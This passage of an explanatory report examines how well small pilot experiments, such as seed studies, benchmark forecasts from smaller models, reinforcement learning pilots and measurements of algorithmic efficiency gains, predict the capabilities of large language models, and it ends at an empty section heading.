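Average benchmark scores depend on the seed much less than these experiments might suggest. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained most of the Pythia models that Baherwani's team later studied. Among 50 runs they found only two outliers in accuracy, both with 410 million parameters and both with sudden spikes in training loss. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained also had similar scores, with a standard deviation across seeds of about one percentage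 point or less on every test except COPA, which has only 100 questions.

But models with similar average scores can have different abilities. Van der Wal's team found that two models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full predictions of five seeds per size. The larger Pythia models became more alike late in training, while the smallest never did. Predictions of rare words differed most. A pilot's average score may therefore be fairly trustworthy even when its result on one new skill is not.

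The toy experiments probably exaggerate the role of luck. Both of Zhao's arithmetic tasks tested models on longer problems than they had trained on, and Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, left this kind of test out of his comparisons because it is so sensitive to seeds and training order. The grammar and exam experiments avoid that problem. However, the Qwen models had already been fully pretrained before the team reset some of their layers, so the split in their results may partly reflect how well the reset layers fitted the others. It doesn't show that models pretrained from scratch would split in the same way.

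Allen-Zhu also found a failure that more seeds probably would not have fixed. He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale in academic research, where changing the seed or data order could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%. All of the models, across several architectures, failed at a simple two-step inference. Given one person's birth year and the fact that a second person was born in the same year, they could only guess the second person's birth year.

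Training larger models with many different seeds would settle the matter, but it is very expensive. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that training its models with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and trained one copy of each instead. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds per method for its 3-billion-parameter models. The average scores of the three standard models were within half a point of one another, which suggests that averages vary little between seeds. But if a fifth of runs at that size learned a particular skill, three seeds would miss it about half the time. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to models above a billion parameters or to more sophisticated abilities than copying and completing patterns.

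## How accurate have benchmark forecasts from smaller models been?

Developers can reduce the role of luck by training many small models and fitting a curve to their scores. Some have published forecasts made this way alongside the large model's actual results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of GPT-4's loss and its score on a coding test. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives forecasts on eight multiple-choice tests for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

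| Target model and test | Target's compute relative to the largest small run | Forecast against result | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on program code | about 10,000 times | close match | negligible |
| GPT-4, third-easiest of six groups of coding problems | about 1,000 times | close match | negligible |
| GPT-4, easiest group | about 1,000 times | GPT-4 did worse than forecast | too high |
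| Llama 3 405B, ARC Challenge | 3,800 times | forecast slightly below the result | slightly too low |
| OLMo 2 13B, MMLU | about 200 times | within 0.3 points | negligible |
| OLMo 2 13B, ARC Easy | about 200 times | 78% forecast, 88% actual | too low |
| OLMo 2 13B, ARC Challenge | about 200 times | 52% forecast, 63% actual | too low |

### GPT-4's coding score

HumanEval, the coding test, asks a model to write short Python functions, and a computer then runs them to see whether they work. The pass rate is the share of attempts that do. OpenAI assumed that the pass rates for a group of problems depend on training compute C as follows:

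−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The constants α and k come from the fit to the small models. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the left side, from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The typical pass rate then rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The smallest models already lie on the curve that leads to 61%, even though their pass rates look close to zero on an ordinary plot.

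The method needs a measurable pass rate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It fitted only problems that every model used in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good as the one for the third-easiest, except for the easiest group. OpenAI registered the forecasts before training ended and used only information from before training began, so it could not have adjusted them to fit the result. This is strong evidence that developers can forecast success on problems that small models occasionally solve, but it doesn't show whether they can do so for problems that small models never solve.

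OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed on hindsight neglect, a task in which a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did better. OpenAI published no forecast for this task, but extending the earlier trend would have given too low a score. The company cited the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

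### Forecasting in two steps

Meta and Bhagia's team both forecast task loss first and then converted it into accuracy, because loss usually follows a smoother curve. Task loss measures how much probability a model assigns to the test's correct answers. Bhagia's team divided it by answer length and predicted it from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, with the same formula that developers use for pretraining loss.

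The second step uses an S-shaped curve, because a model with a high task loss can only guess, while one with a very low task loss gets nearly everything right. For ARC Challenge, the fitted curve was:

accuracy = 1 − 0.78 / (1 + e^(−5.91 × (task loss − 0.71)))

In the middle of this curve, an error of 0.01 in the task loss changes the accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The first step of the forecast in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* used only runs of up to 10²² FLOP, while the target model would use 3.8 × 10²⁵. For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small runs. Only the first step therefore had to extrapolate across the whole gap in compute, which probably helped. Meta showed the result for only this benchmark, so its success is weak evidence of how often the method works.

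Bhagia and colleagues tested it more widely. They trained a "ladder" of sixteen models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. Together the ladder cost about 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. For the smaller target, the errors of each step, relative to the true value, were as follows:

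| Test | Error in the forecast loss | Error in accuracy when given the true loss | Error when both steps are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC Challenge, the errors from the two steps added up. The first step predicted a task loss of about 0.80, but the actual loss was about 0.75. The S-curve converts a loss of 0.80 into an accuracy of 51%, and a loss of 0.75 into 57%. The model scored about 62%, so the wrong loss accounted for roughly six points of the underestimate and the wrong curve for nearly five. On BoolQ, the errors partly cancelled, so the final forecast was good even though the loss forecast was bad. CommonsenseQA has a flatter S-curve,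 so a large error in the loss had less effect on the accuracy forecast.

The team also tried a version of the loss that included the probabilities of the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues had shown also affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This version converted into accuracy more reliably on average, but its values fell within such a narrow range that small errors in the predicted loss caused large errors in the predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to chance accuracy and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. With this version, the MMLU forecast for the 13-billion-parameter model missed by 10 points instead of 0.3. Using the loss on ordinary web text instead cut the ARC Challenge error for the same model from 11 points to 2.5, but more than doubled the error on HellaSwag. A developer who has to choose a version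 before training the target model can't know which will work best on a given test.

Bhagia and colleagues found a warning sign of inaccurate forecasts in how much the task loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated between the last ten copies saved during training. Across ten tests, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the later error in converting loss into accuracy. When they cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the smaller target's to 0.1%, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. For a larger target with 32 billion parameters, the full ladder's forecasts were within three points on three of the steadier tests and again less accurate on both ARC tests.

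All of these forecasts concern the cloze format, which has no lettered options. On the lettered format, the ladder models scored no better than chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Bhagia's team instead used checkpoints of the target models, taken from up to about halfway through training for the smaller model and a quarter of the way for the larger. This gave a very accurate forecast for MMLU but required far more compute than a set of pilots. In each target model, lettered scores began rising sharply at the same point in training on every test, which supports the idea that the model was learning to match answers to letters rather than learning the subjects.

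### How many tasks follow a predictable curve?

Eight tests, selected partly because their scores were not too noisy, may give too favourable an impression. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks on which Gadre's team had tested its models. They looked at whether the scores followed a simple formula:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

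Here the loss is the model's loss on a held-out validation text, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly in this way. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- Inverse: scores get worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction, for example by falling and then rising.
- Noisy: scores tend to improve, but with so much scatter that the curve is unreliable.
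- Trendless: scores have no clear relationship to the loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stay low and then rise steeply, along an S-shaped curve.

Of these patterns, breakthroughs most clearly lead small trials to underestimate a large model. An inverse trend also leads to underestimates if it later reverses, as it did for hindsight neglect. With the other patterns, an extrapolation can be too high or too low.

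According to Bhagia and colleagues, Gadre's team forecast the average error over 17 tasks. Such a forecast can be accurate even if the results on many individual tasks are irregular, because some of the irregularities cancel out. But a developer could not use the average to predict whether the large model will have a particular ability.

The choice of validation text could even reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, and plotted their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against their loss. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on program code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same. RedPajama includes program code, so training on it probably lowered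 the loss on code without an equal benefit for conversation. A C4 model with the same loss on code would then tend to be better overall, and so get the higher CoQA score.

Some of the irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the data from Gadre's team, but followed a clean curve in another set of experiments that used a different number of answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in that second set because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend did appear over the wider range that Gadre's team had covered. One version of the testing software marked wrong answers as correct on a test called SIQA, so Lourie and colleagues left it out of their analysis. A strange curve is therefore a reason to check the test before drawing conclusions about the model. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods of measuring and fitting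 may make more tasks predictable.

### Better forecasts under tighter conditions

In December 2025, researchers at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for pass rates. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores zero. For example, a score of 40% on a test with four options per question becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%.

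Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores directly to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts missed by two percentage points on average. The largest average miss was 5.6 points, on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The relative error was about 2%, compared with 6% to 7% for two-step methods, a difference they attribute to errors compounding between the steps. On ARC Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the small runs better than one of the direct formulas did but gave a worse forecast, so a close fit to small runs does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

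Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. Their one-step formula did worse than a two-step method on half of their tests. The number of constants may explain the difference. Their one-step formula had seven, which they had to estimate from only the final scores of sixteen models. Krajewski's formula has two, and his team had runs at dozens of compute budgets, all with the same ratio of text to parameters.

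The Apple result depends on having pilot models that can already do the task to some extent. For this test, Krajewski and colleagues excluded any run that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. Their formula can therefore describe how an ability grows once it is visible, but a developer whose pilot models all score at chance cannot fit it. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task.

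Forecasts also depend on the training data. Models trained on C4 alone, instead of a mixture with code and maths, still improved on general questions but did no better than guessing on the coding and maths tests. A forecast based on one dataset would have been badly wrong for the other, even with identical compute. Berti and colleagues similarly note that pretraining loss can fail to predict ability at all when a test differs from the training data.

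The most precise forecasts are of loss. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, a November 2026 paper from Meta, forecast the loss throughout training as well as at the end. They trained models of different sizes under matching conditions and rescaled both the training time and the loss, and the curves then fell almost exactly on top of one another. This gives a common shape, Φ(x), where x is the fraction of training completed. An ordinary scaling law supplies the final loss:

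loss at x = (1 − Φ(x)) × L₀ + Φ(x) × final loss

L₀ is a constant from the fit, and Φ(x) falls to 1 at the end of training. From runs with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, the team forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% along the whole curve. But the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, so the 7-billion-parameter run needed only about three times the compute of the largest small run. With the constants that Besiroglu's team found for the DeepMind data, this increase in scale would lower the loss by only about 3%, so the error could be up to about a sixth of the expected improvement.

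Bu and colleagues also tested a much larger gap, using Microsoft's published data on the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 and the smaller models that preceded it. When extrapolated to about 130 times more compute, their curve missed the loss by 0.34% on average and the final loss by less than 0.3%. However, the test was retrospective. They took the law for the final loss from Microsoft and used three early checkpoints of MAI-Base-2 itself to fit the shape of the curve.

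The paper's recipe uses the same optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), ratio of text to parameters and shape of learning-rate schedule at every size. It also requires pilots of at least about 2 billion parameters when there are 20 tokens per parameter. The paper includes close fits for benchmark scores such as HellaSwag accuracy, but its forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model and MAI-Base-2 were of loss, so a developer would still need a second step to learn what those models can do.

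### Why these results are compatible

The 39% figure from Lourie's team is the share of tasks that follow one type of curve, whereas Krajewski and colleagues at Apple measured the error of their forecasts on twelve popular benchmarks. Lourie's team counted the breakthrough pattern as irregular because their formula could not describe it. The Apple formula is more flexible and S-shaped, so some of the 28 irregular tasks might count as predictable under it, provided that the small models had already begun to improve.

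The experiments also differ in how much they held constant. Lourie and colleagues examined results across training datasets and testing methods, while both newer papers fitted each curve to models that shared a recipe. The precision of the newer forecasts applies only to target models that use the same recipe, so a forecast may no longer hold if the developer changes the data mixture between the pilots and the final run.

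Accuracy also depends on how far a forecast extrapolates. Krajewski's average error of two points comes from targets at most 6.7 times larger than the runs used to fit the curve, so it can't be used to estimate the error for targets a thousand times larger. OpenAI and Meta did forecast well across gaps of that size, but only on problems that small models could sometimes solve and on a single science test. Before relying on a curve, a developer can check it by leaving out the largest pilot runs and forecasting their scores from the smaller ones. This would identify many of the noisy and trendless tasks, but not a breakthrough that begins above the size of the largest pilot.

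### A trend over time is a different kind of forecast

For most of the newest models, outsiders have no small runs to extrapolate from, so they track how scores rise from one release to the next. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the earlier trend. Epoch AI had estimated that trend in September at about 14 points a year, so a gain of 13 points in five months was more than twice as fast.

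Extending the trend in the index's best scores would have underestimated Fable 5.2, but this is not an example of a small-scale experiment underestimating a large model. The trend follows the best score from any company over time, so it reflects the combined effects of more compute, better data and new training methods. A forecast from small-scale experiments compares models that are trained the same way and differ mainly in scale. Anthropic's own small-scale experiments might have predicted the new score accurately or missed it badly, and the index doesn't show which.

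## Can reinforcement learning that fails on a small model succeed on a large one?

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek made no progress with this method on two small models, then used it on a very large one with great success. This is one of the clearest cases of small trials underestimating a large model. But other teams have since made the method work on small models, so the number of parameters was probably not the only reason for DeepSeek's different results.

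### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. Nobody shows the model a solution, so it can learn only from its own successes.

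DeepSeek's report on its model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes drawing 16 answers to each problem and giving each one a weight:

weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all 16 are wrong, they all get a weight of zero and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which a model can learn without solving anything.) The model's initial success rate therefore determines how many problems it can learn from:

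| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that at least one of 16 is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |

Models with success rates of 0.1% and 1% both look incapable on an ordinary test, but during reinforcement learning the second would have something to learn from about nine times as often.

*Wan-R1* (2026) describes an extreme case, a 5-billion-parameter video model that almost never solved a maze. Reinforcement learning alone gave poor results. When the researchers first trained the model on examples, reinforcement learning improved it well beyond the level it had reached from the examples alone.

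Occasional rewards may not be enough for a model to learn a task, because it can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model that picks the correct step too rarely can get stuck. Training then reinforces faulty reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer. A model that initially picks the correct step more often learns the task with the same rewards.

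### DeepSeek's failed pilots

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The main test was AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students in which every answer is a number. Neither model improved meaningfully. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves, and the extra reasoning did not make them more accurate.

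The company then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, which all improved substantially. The largest became DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the underlying model and advised researchers to test it on "sufficiently large and expressive models".

DeepSeek describes the failed pilots only briefly and gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how close they came to working. The larger models also differed from one another in more than size. The 32-billion-parameter model came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other two were DeepSeek's own.

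The revised version of the report also contains evidence against a simple size limit. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 steps, and the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose a model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to make sure it had not already learned from a reasoning model's written solutions. The 7B model still scored far below the 47.0% that Qwen2.5-32B reached after similar training.

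DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, using 800,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. The model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore has enough capacity for this kind of reasoning, even if reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it.

### Small models that learned

Within months, other teams got much better results from reinforcement learning on small models. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, surveyed their attempts to replicate DeepSeek's work. These are some of the models that started from a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining:

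| Model after reinforcement learning | Base model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.7% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.3% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen run | Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% |
| VAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.4% |

MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run with less than a quarter of the parameters. Its developers had designed its pretraining to prepare it for reinforcement learning. *MiMo* (2025) reports that they pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens and improved the software that extracts equations and code from web pages. Mathematics and code made up about 70% of the text in the second stage of pretraining. The data also included solutions written by more advanced reasoning models.

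This gave MiMo a large head start over models of similar size. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 32.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.0% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. If each attempt at a problem had a 0.3% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts would contain no right answer about 95% of the time. A pilot using Llama could easily have failed where one using MiMo succeeded. However, MiMo scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the general knowledge exam.

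Reinforcement learning raised MiMo's score by 23.5 percentage points, less than half of its final score. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score, which started lower, by 62 points. MiMo's result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can work at 7 billion parameters, but not that it helps a small model as much as a large one.

Training methods had also changed. Zhang and colleagues describe teams filtering out problems that a model always or never solves, because neither kind helps it learn. Some teams also allowed longer answers, since an answer that is cut off gets no reward even if its reasoning was sound. For difficult programming problems, MiMo's developers gave partial credit based on which tests the code passed.

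The training recipe made a considerable difference even with the same base model. VAPO scored 13 points higher than DeepSeek's own run on Qwen2.5-32B. The 6.6-point gap between the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less informative, because it amounts to only two of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

A training recipe that suits a large model can also make a small one look less capable than it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports experiments with a 0.8-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching for information. Its average score rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%, depending on the reward. The all-or-nothing reward did worst with all three random seeds, even though the score counted only exact answers. Partial credit during training let the model learn from partly correct answers before it could get whole answers right.

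### A threshold in ability rather than size

These results suggest that reinforcement learning requires a minimum initial success rate rather than a minimum number of parameters. Larger models usually start with a higher success rate, but better or longer pretraining can also raise it.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the models on puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was right.

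A model's pretraining loss predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with longer pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. A pilot on a poorly pretrained model can therefore underestimate both the final score and the benefit of further reinforcement learning.

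Many researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes existing successes more frequent. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) explains that a base model often catches up with its trained version when both get many attempts at a problem. This resembles nost's view that scale makes existing abilities more reliable. But Shen and colleagues found that the effect depended on difficulty. On easy puzzles, training reinforced moves the model already preferred, while on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent.

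Before abandoning a method, a developer can draw hundreds of answers per problem from the base model and count how many problems it solves at least once. If it solves some, more attempts per problem or easier training problems may be enough to get learning started. If it solves none, switching to a better base model is more promising. *Primitives and Paths* cautions that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of reasoning.

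Size can still matter within one model family. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) compares two Qwen2.5 models trained without an answer key, using rewards based on the models' own outputs. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one such method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 58.2% to 74.6%. The 0.5-billion-parameter model started at 23.4%, and its performance collapsed under the same method. Its attempts at a problem often included no correct answer, so it was rewarded for wrong ones. Training with an answer key would not have rewarded those answers, so this is a harsher test of small models than DeepSeek's method.

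### Trials that stop too early

A pilot can also mislead because it is too short, even if the model is large enough. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores change as reinforcement learning continues. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They mostly used an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training. Its scores followed an S-shaped curve:

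score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B measures efficiency, meaning how steeply the score rises around C_mid.

A method can have an early midpoint but a low ceiling. For example, suppose two hypothetical methods both start at 20%, with B = 1. Method X has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while method Y has a ceiling of 70% and a midpoint of 7,000 GPU-hours.

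| GPU-hours | Method X (invented) | Method Y (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 31% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 38% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 55% |
| 64,000 | 50% | 65% |

A developer who stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose X, which is nine points ahead. At 64,000 GPU-hours, Y would have been 15 points better. The first sign of this appears between 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, when Y gains seven points and X only four. The developer would therefore learn more from comparing how fast the two methods are improving than from comparing their scores.

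Khatri and colleagues found crossovers of this kind. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 moved the midpoint from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours but raised the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%. Increasing the batch size, the amount of data used for each update, from 768 to 2,048 had almost the same effect. Based on repeated runs, the error in the estimated ceiling seems to be about two points, so these differences are probably real, though small.

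"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" combines the best training choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tests it on an 8-billion-parameter model and on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its estimated performance ceiling was 71%.

The value of individual components also changed with the model. Calculating the final layer more precisely made little difference to the smaller model under the full recipe, but it improved Scout. A team that tested only the smaller model might have dropped this change, just as a small trial can undervalue an architecture change whose benefit grows with scale. The small trial also made a training objective called GSPO look better than it was. GSPO sometimes caused a run to fail partway through, and the team could recover the smaller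 model by restarting from a saved copy, but restarts did not help Scout.

### How far ahead the curves can predict

ScaleRL's longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the second half. This forecast was easier than it sounds because, on their curve, the model had already made about 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point and would reach about 98% by the end.

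Forecasting from before the midpoint is much harder. Suppose method Y had a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 10,600 GPU-hours. Its scores at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours would all be within one point of those in the table, but at 64,000 it would score 80% instead of 65%. A developer with only the early scores could see that Y was improving faster than X, but not how good it would become. For this reason, Shen and colleagues did not try to estimate ceilings from their short runs.

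Some methods also become unstable later in training. When Khatri and colleagues tried a recipe based on DeepSeek's, it broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more answers ran past the length limit. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier scores would not have predicted this. The share of cut-off answers was a better warning sign. On the smaller model, training was usually unstable when that share was 10% to 15%.

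In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its benchmark scores, and then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute in total. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but varied more on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had mainly checked their forecasts on problems from the same collection as the training data, which is an easier test.

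Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-curve with a formula that adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so the early scores did not show which would fit the later ones better. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula's steady gains, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicts.

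Each of these curves describes a longer run of the same model on the same training data. Khatri and colleagues had trained their models on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, so the models could already solve some problems when it began. DeepSeek's early pilots had no such training and barely improved. A curve fitted to their scores could not have predicted how the 671-billion-parameter model would perform.

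## Do small experiments understate the value of better algorithms?

Developers also use pilots to decide whether to adopt a new training method. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old one's result. If the old method takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 10²⁰, the gain is 3. For some methods the gain grows with compute, so a pilot will undervalue them. Researchers have usually treated the gain as a fixed property of the method, and so would expect a gain of 3 in a pilot to mean a threefold saving on the final run.

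### Why the gain can grow

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute. Suppose that the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum E falls as a power of compute, with exponent a for the old method and b for the new one:

old method: L − E = K_old / C^a

new method: L − E = K_new / C^b

Take a model trained with compute C by the new method, and work out how much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. Dividing that amount by C gives the gain:

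gain(C) = (K_old / K_new)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's loss falls more steeply, b is larger than a and the gain grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, an older type of network, and 0.093 for the transformer, the design that has largely replaced it since 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can access all the earlier tokens directly. The small difference between the exponents makes b/a − 1 equal to 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

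By the same arithmetic, a method can start out worse and still be better at scale. A new method with these exponents might need twice as much compute as the old one in a pilot of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a gain of 0.5. It would break even at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and need about 44 times less compute than the old one at 10²³ FLOP. A developer who ran only the pilot would drop the new method.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold improvement

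In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that training algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to identify the inventions responsible. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

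The largest gain from a single component was 1.87-fold. It came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after each layer to before it. A newer optimizer gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a predicted total of 21.7, but when the team compared the modern transformer with the LSTM directly, they found a gain of only 7.9. They suspect that components work best with others of their own generation, so swapping out one at a time exaggerates its importance.

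Adding published estimates for inventions the team could not test, such as better training data and mixture-of-experts models, raised the total to about 76. That still left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing factor appeared when they trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3. At a loss of 4.4, which takes far more compute to reach, it was 29-fold according to the fitted curves. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 training budgets gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

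The newer components did not behave this way. A "retro" transformer, with four of them replaced by their older versions, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. The optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. A small experiment would therefore have measured the value of most of these inventions fairly well.

The other change that became more valuable with scale was the correction to Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Gundlach's team derived a formula for its value from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, which gives a gain of about 1.0× at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.4× at 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. A developer following the wrong advice at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have lost almost nothing, so a pilot of that size could not have revealed the error.

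For a typical large training budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the reconstruction is as follows:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Corrected balance of size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The remaining gap to the estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5-fold. The team thinks it could come from better data, inventions they left out or errors in their exponents.

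### How far to trust the extrapolation

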